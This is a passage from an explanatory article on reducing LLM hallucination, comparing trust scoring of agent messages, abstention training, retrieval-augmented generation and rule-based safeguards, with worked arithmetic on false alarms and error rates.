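Regeneration is easier to judge because the success rate still includes every customer, and Huang and Mueller report that it raised that rate in all three domains. In one example, the agent tried to look up several orders at once, although its instructions allowed only one tool call at a time. TLM gave the message a low score, and after the rewrite the agent looked up a single order. In another, a customer wanted a wool coat and the agent started looking up a fleece jacket. After the rewrite, it told the customer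 that there were no coats but some fleece jackets.

In these examples the original agent failed and the one with trust scoring succeeded, but the rewrite may not have made the difference, because agents often fail a task on one attempt and complete it on the next. The overall success rates are better evidence. Researchers also can't use the benchmark to measure how often a low score identified a faulty message. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) points out that τ²-bench has no labels for individual turns, so researchers can only compare scores with the outcome of the whole task.

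Independent results on the same benchmark are mixed. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) tested many uncertainty scores with five models on τ²-bench and another tool-use benchmark. They helped create UQLM, the free alternative from CVS Health. They didn't test TLM, but they did test the contradiction measure from Chen and Mueller's method by comparing an agent's closing message with those from three repeated runs. Its AUROC was 0.832 at best and no better than chance in several cases. Comparing the actions taken in each run usually worked better. No score was reliable for every model and domain, and Bouchard and Chauhan advise companies to test any score on their own agent before relying on it.

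Most of Bouchard and Chauhan's scores need a completed run, whereas TLM has to score a message during the conversation. In a smaller test closer to that situation, they kept the conversation fixed and had GPT-4o mini regenerate only its next action. The best AUROC was 0.588. The test covered one model and 50 airline tasks, and TLM uses more than consistency, but the result suggests that agreement on the next step only weakly predicts whether the whole task will succeed.

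### False alarms over a long run

Even a low rate of false alarms adds up when software scores every message. Suppose 5% of correct messages fall below the threshold, and a typical task takes 20 messages. If the false alarms are independent, the chance that a run with no mistakes triggers none is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%, so escalation would interrupt about 64% of these runs. To interrupt only 5% of them, the company would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.26% per message, or one in 390.

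False alarms probably aren't independent. An unusual but legitimate request might lower the score of every message in one conversation, while an ordinary conversation triggers no alarms. The same 5% false-alarm rate would then interrupt fewer runs than if the alarms were independent. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's errors are correlated across steps, in experiments with four models and runs of up to 50 steps.

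Correlation also means that a company can't multiply the scores of individual messages to get the chance that the whole run succeeds. Lin and colleagues give the example of two steps that each succeed half the time. Multiplying gives a 25% chance that both succeed. But if the same coin toss decides both steps, the run succeeds 50% of the time if both steps succeed on heads, and never if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails. A score of 50% for each step is perfectly calibrated in both cases.

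False alarms do less damage with regeneration than with escalation, because an unnecessary rewrite takes some time and computation but leaves the customer with the agent. Better discrimination would help with both, but recent AI agents have a mixed record on it. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between 2024 and mid-2026, asking the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, an earlier version of the customer-service benchmark. It did not generally improve on GAIA, a set of more open-ended research tasks, where some of the newest models did worse.

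The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, Princeton University's summary of this work, warns that an agent can be well calibrated and still fail to tell its successes from its failures. The study tested agents' own confidence, not TLM, so it doesn't show whether a separate scoring system would do better, but it does show that a company can't assume newer models will solve the problem.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest adjusting the threshold for the importance of the task, how easily someone could reverse the action, and the risk that has built up during the session. A score too low for issuing a refund could then still be high enough for looking up an order. Cleanlab's advice to ask for human approval before a low-scoring tool call fits this approach, since an employee would approve only that action and could leave the rest of the conversation to the agent.

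## How scoring compares with other ways to reduce hallucination

Instead of reviewing a fifth of its chatbot's answers, a company could try to prevent the errors. It could choose a model trained to abstain, or say "I don't know", when in doubt. It could also give the model documents to answer from, or design the surrounding software so that some errors can't happen. Scoring leaves the model unchanged and looks for errors after it answers, so scoring would be unnecessary if the other methods could eliminate hallucination.

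### Can hallucination be eliminated?

The best-known argument that hallucination can't be eliminated is a mathematical proof in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024). The proof treats a language model as a computable function (one that a program can carry out) that returns an answer to every question. It assumes that each question has exactly one correct answer and counts any other answer as a hallucination.

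The proof starts with a numbered list of models and a numbered list of questions. The correct answer to question 1 is chosen to differ from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 to differ from model 2's, and so on down the lists. Every model is then wrong at least once, however its developer built or trained it. Each model can be made wrong infinitely often by choosing a correct answer to question 100 that none of the first 100 models gives, and following the same rule for every other question. Each model then fails on every question from its own number onwards.

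The proof is valid but narrow. It defines the "correct" answers as ones the models get wrong, so it doesn't show how often a chatbot will misstate a refund policy. Infinitely many errors can also be very rare. A model that failed only on questions longer than a million words would fail on infinitely many, but few users would ever see an error. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes a similar argument. Xu and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't cover a model that can get the facts from a database or search engine, and that a model that never answers doesn't hallucinate.

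The proof sets a limit on scoring. Xu and colleagues treat a group of models as a single model, so the theorem also covers a chatbot combined with a scorer made from other language models. If the pair answers some questions outside its training data, no threshold can guarantee that it will be right on every conceivable one, but Mueller's argument doesn't depend on such a guarantee.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that hallucination comes from how developers train models. They begin with base models, which are trained only to predict text, and show that producing a valid statement is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones. Roughly, a base model's error rate is at least twice the rate at which it would misclassify statements if used to judge them true or false. Arbitrary facts such as birthdays follow no pattern that a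 model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong, because the share of facts seen once is a good estimate of the share never seen.

This result doesn't extend to finished products. Kalai and colleagues write that hallucinations are inevitable "only for base models" and describe a simple exception, a program that answers questions from a fixed list, does arithmetic with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it can't answer most questions. Premise 1 of Mueller's argument, that errors will always occur, is therefore a forecast about broadly useful models rather than a proven result.

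### Training the model to abstain

Most of the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains when it is uncertain.

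They propose penalising wrong answers and stating the penalty in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is the test's confidence threshold. If *t* is 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so answering is better than abstaining only when the model is more than 90% sure. A model that is 80% sure would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point by answering, while one that is 95% sure would average half a point.

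A model that abstains when its confidence is low applies something much like Mueller's threshold to itself. This needs no extra calls to a scoring system, but it depends on the model's own estimate of its confidence. A model that has learned the wrong year for a battle and assigns it high confidence will still answer. Abstention also leaves a reviewer without a draft, whereas a low trust score comes with one that may well be right. A company can raise or lower its own threshold in an afternoon, but it usually can't change how readily a commercial model abstains.

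Lim and Mueller have a different explanation of why models guess. They think wrong answers are common because providers of general-purpose consumer AI, such as OpenAI, have an incentive to make their products seem extremely helpful. If either explanation were complete, the big developers' models should guess about equally often, since all of them compete on benchmarks and sell to consumers.

Artificial Analysis (2025), an independent testing firm, created a test called AA-Omniscience because grading without a penalty for wrong answers encourages models, and the labs that train them, to attempt every question. The firm's "hallucination rate" is how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it didn't answer correctly. The table shows the rates from autumn 2026.

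| Model | Developer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |

The GPT-6.2 figure comes from Artificial Analysis' post *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). The other three figures come from the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026).

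The spread suggests that developers' choices matter a lot. OpenAI, the company Lim and Mueller singled out, has the highest rate of the three, which fits their view. But Google, which also sells to consumers, has the lowest. At the time of the October post, Google was offering both Gemini models only to selected users, so the pressure to seem helpful may have been weaker. OpenAI has also shown that a developer can change the rate quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra was guessing somewhat more often than GPT-6 Astra.

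The benchmarks are changing as well. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on this test 10% of the weight in the firm's main index and avoiding hallucination another 5%. If a model fails to answer 40% of the questions correctly, getting half of those wrong and abstaining on the rest, answering one more doubtful question raises its expected score only if the answer is at least 77% likely to be right. A developer who wants to top this index therefore has some reason to teach a model to abstain, as Kalai and colleagues hoped.

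A low rate doesn't mean high accuracy. On Artificial Analysis's leaderboard in September, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%, but Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%. GPT-6.2 Astra, which guesses the most of the four models in the table, was second to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy.

The hallucination rate measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer, so a model with a lower rate can still give a larger share of wrong answers. Suppose one model knows 60 answers out of 100 and guesses wrongly on half of the rest, so 25% of its 80 answers are wrong. A second model knows only 20 and guesses wrongly on a tenth of the rest. Its hallucination rate is five times lower, but 29% of its 28 answers are wrong. A company choosing between them needs to know both the accuracy and the hallucination rate, preferably measured on its own questions.

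In April 2024, Raza Habib of Humanloop said that hallucination would be solvable within a year, which was too optimistic about the date. When Artificial Analysis launched its test in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to answer a difficult question wrongly than correctly. Gemini 4 Argon's 4% came a year later, and it shows that a developer can almost stop a capable model from guessing when it doesn't have the answer. That is a large part of what people meant by solving hallucination, but it doesn't cover errors in reasoning, reading documents or using tools.

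### Grounding answers in documents

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) finds relevant documents and puts them in the prompt, so a model can answer a question about a company's refund policy even if the policy wasn't in its training data. Unlike abstention and scoring, RAG supplies missing knowledge, and it is usually the first thing to build for questions about a company's own business.

Retrieval leaves several kinds of error. The search may return the wrong document, or nothing useful, and a model that tends to guess will then guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that retrieval also doesn't help much with counting or arithmetic. Tamber, Bao and colleagues report in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that models frequently add unsupported claims or contradict the text even with the right document in the prompt.

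Scoring works well with retrieval because a scorer can compare the answer with the retrieved document. LlamaIndex, which makes software for building retrieval systems, documents how to add Cleanlab's scores to them. *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (Sardana and Mueller, 2025) tests such checks by comparing five detectors on six datasets. TLM and a plain LLM-as-a-judge both used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The other three were models trained for the purpose: Prometheus 2, which imitates human ratings; Lynx, which gives a pass or fail; and HHEM, which estimates whether an answer is consistent with the retrieved text.

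| Dataset | Questions | Best detectors |
|---|---|---|
| FinQA | Financial reports, often with several steps of reasoning | TLM and the LLM judge |
| FinanceBench | Straightforward questions about company filings | TLM and the LLM judge |
| PubMedQA | Abstracts of medical research | Prometheus and TLM |
| CovidQA | Scientific articles related to Covid-19 | TLM, then Prometheus and the LLM judge |
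| DROP | Counting, sorting and arithmetic on Wikipedia passages | TLM, then the LLM judge |
| ELI5 | Simple explanations of complicated ideas | Prometheus and TLM |

TLM was at or near the top every time, though this was Cleanlab's own comparison. No detector did very well on ELI5. Its errors include explanations simplified to the point of inaccuracy, and where that point lies is partly a matter of judgement. On DROP, only TLM and the LLM judge seemed useful. Some detectors did little better than chance on some datasets, and Sardana and Mueller advise companies to consider their own field before choosing one. They could test Lynx only on FinQA and ELI5, because its training data included the other four datasets.

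Cleanlab counts any incorrect answer as a hallucination, which also puts HHEM at a disadvantage here. If the software retrieves last year's refund policy and the model repeats it faithfully, the answer is wrong but still consistent with the retrieved text, which is what HHEM checks.

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), a later paper, gives one reason for caution about results like these. It compares five detectors, not including TLM, on errors that models made naturally and on errors that researchers created for a test set called HaluEval. Every detector's F1 score, which combines the share of flagged answers that are wrong with the share of wrong answers that are flagged, was above 0.8 on HaluEval and below 0.7 on the natural errors. A detector that does very well on manufactured errors may therefore do worse in use.

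The other reason, Sardana and Mueller argue, is that specially trained detectors may not keep up as new models make new kinds of errors, while TLM and LLM judges can run on any new model. But in a comparison in *SIRIN* (2026) on RAGTruth, a dataset of retrieval errors, a four-billion-parameter judge trained on labelled examples had AUROCs of 0.918 to 0.935. GPT-5.4-mini, used as a judge without such training, had 0.820 to 0.888. A company already has to label some of its answers to set a threshold. If it labels enough, it could train its own detector, which might do better than a general one, at least until the company changes its model.

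### Designing the system to prevent errors

Dan Klein, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-founder of the AI company Scaled Cognition, argues that developers should build reliability into the model instead of adding a check at the end. Klein has a commercial interest in this approach, as Mueller had in scoring. The approach is appealing because if a model can't make a particular error, developers don't need a threshold or a reviewer to catch it, and there are no false alarms.

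Most companies can't build their own model, but they can apply the same principle to the software around it. Ordinary code would have rejected the invoice dated February 31 and could have enforced the limit of one tool call at a time in Huang and Mueller's customer-service test. For errors like these, a rule is cheaper and more dependable than a score. A company should write the rules first and then measure what scoring adds, or it will credit the scores with catching errors that a few lines of code would have caught.

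But rules catch only the errors someone has foreseen. If the model had dated the invoice February 21 instead of February 12, the date would have passed any calendar check, but a scorer given the invoice might have flagged it. Code also can't easily detect that an agent is looking up a fleece jacket for a customer who wants a wool coat.

A company can also limit what the model is allowed to do. Xu and colleagues recommend "fences", lists of critical tasks that nobody should automate fully. An agent with no access to the refund system can't issue a wrong refund, whatever its trust score. But such limits also prevent the agent from doing some of the work the company bought it to do, such as issuing correct refunds.

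### Scoring the errors that remain

How much scoring helps a cautious model depends on which errors the model still makes. Suppose two models are asked the same 1,000 questions. The eager one gets 600 right and 200 wrong, and says "I don't know" to 200. The cautious one gets 570 right and 40 wrong, and declines to answer 390. As in the earlier chatbot example, the scores flag about 13% of right answers and, at best, 80% of wrong ones.

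| System | Right answers sent | Wrong answers sent | Share of sent answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eager model | 600 | 200 | 25% |
| Eager model, scores catch 80% of errors | 520 | 40 | 7.1% |
| Cautious model | 570 | 40 | 6.6% |
| Cautious model, scores catch 80% of errors | 494 | 8 | 1.6% |
| Cautious model, scores catch 40% of errors | 494 | 24 | 4.6% |

Here the cautious model alone does slightly better than the eager one with scoring, and it needs no reviewers. Adding scores to the cautious model might cut its errors by four-fifths, but the reduction could well be much smaller, because a model that abstains when unsure has already removed many of the answers that repeated sampling and self-rating would flag. Its remaining errors are more likely to be consistent and confident, which makes them the hardest for such scores to detect. Documents, rules or a scorer based on a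 different model have a better chance of catching these errors because they add information the first model lacks.
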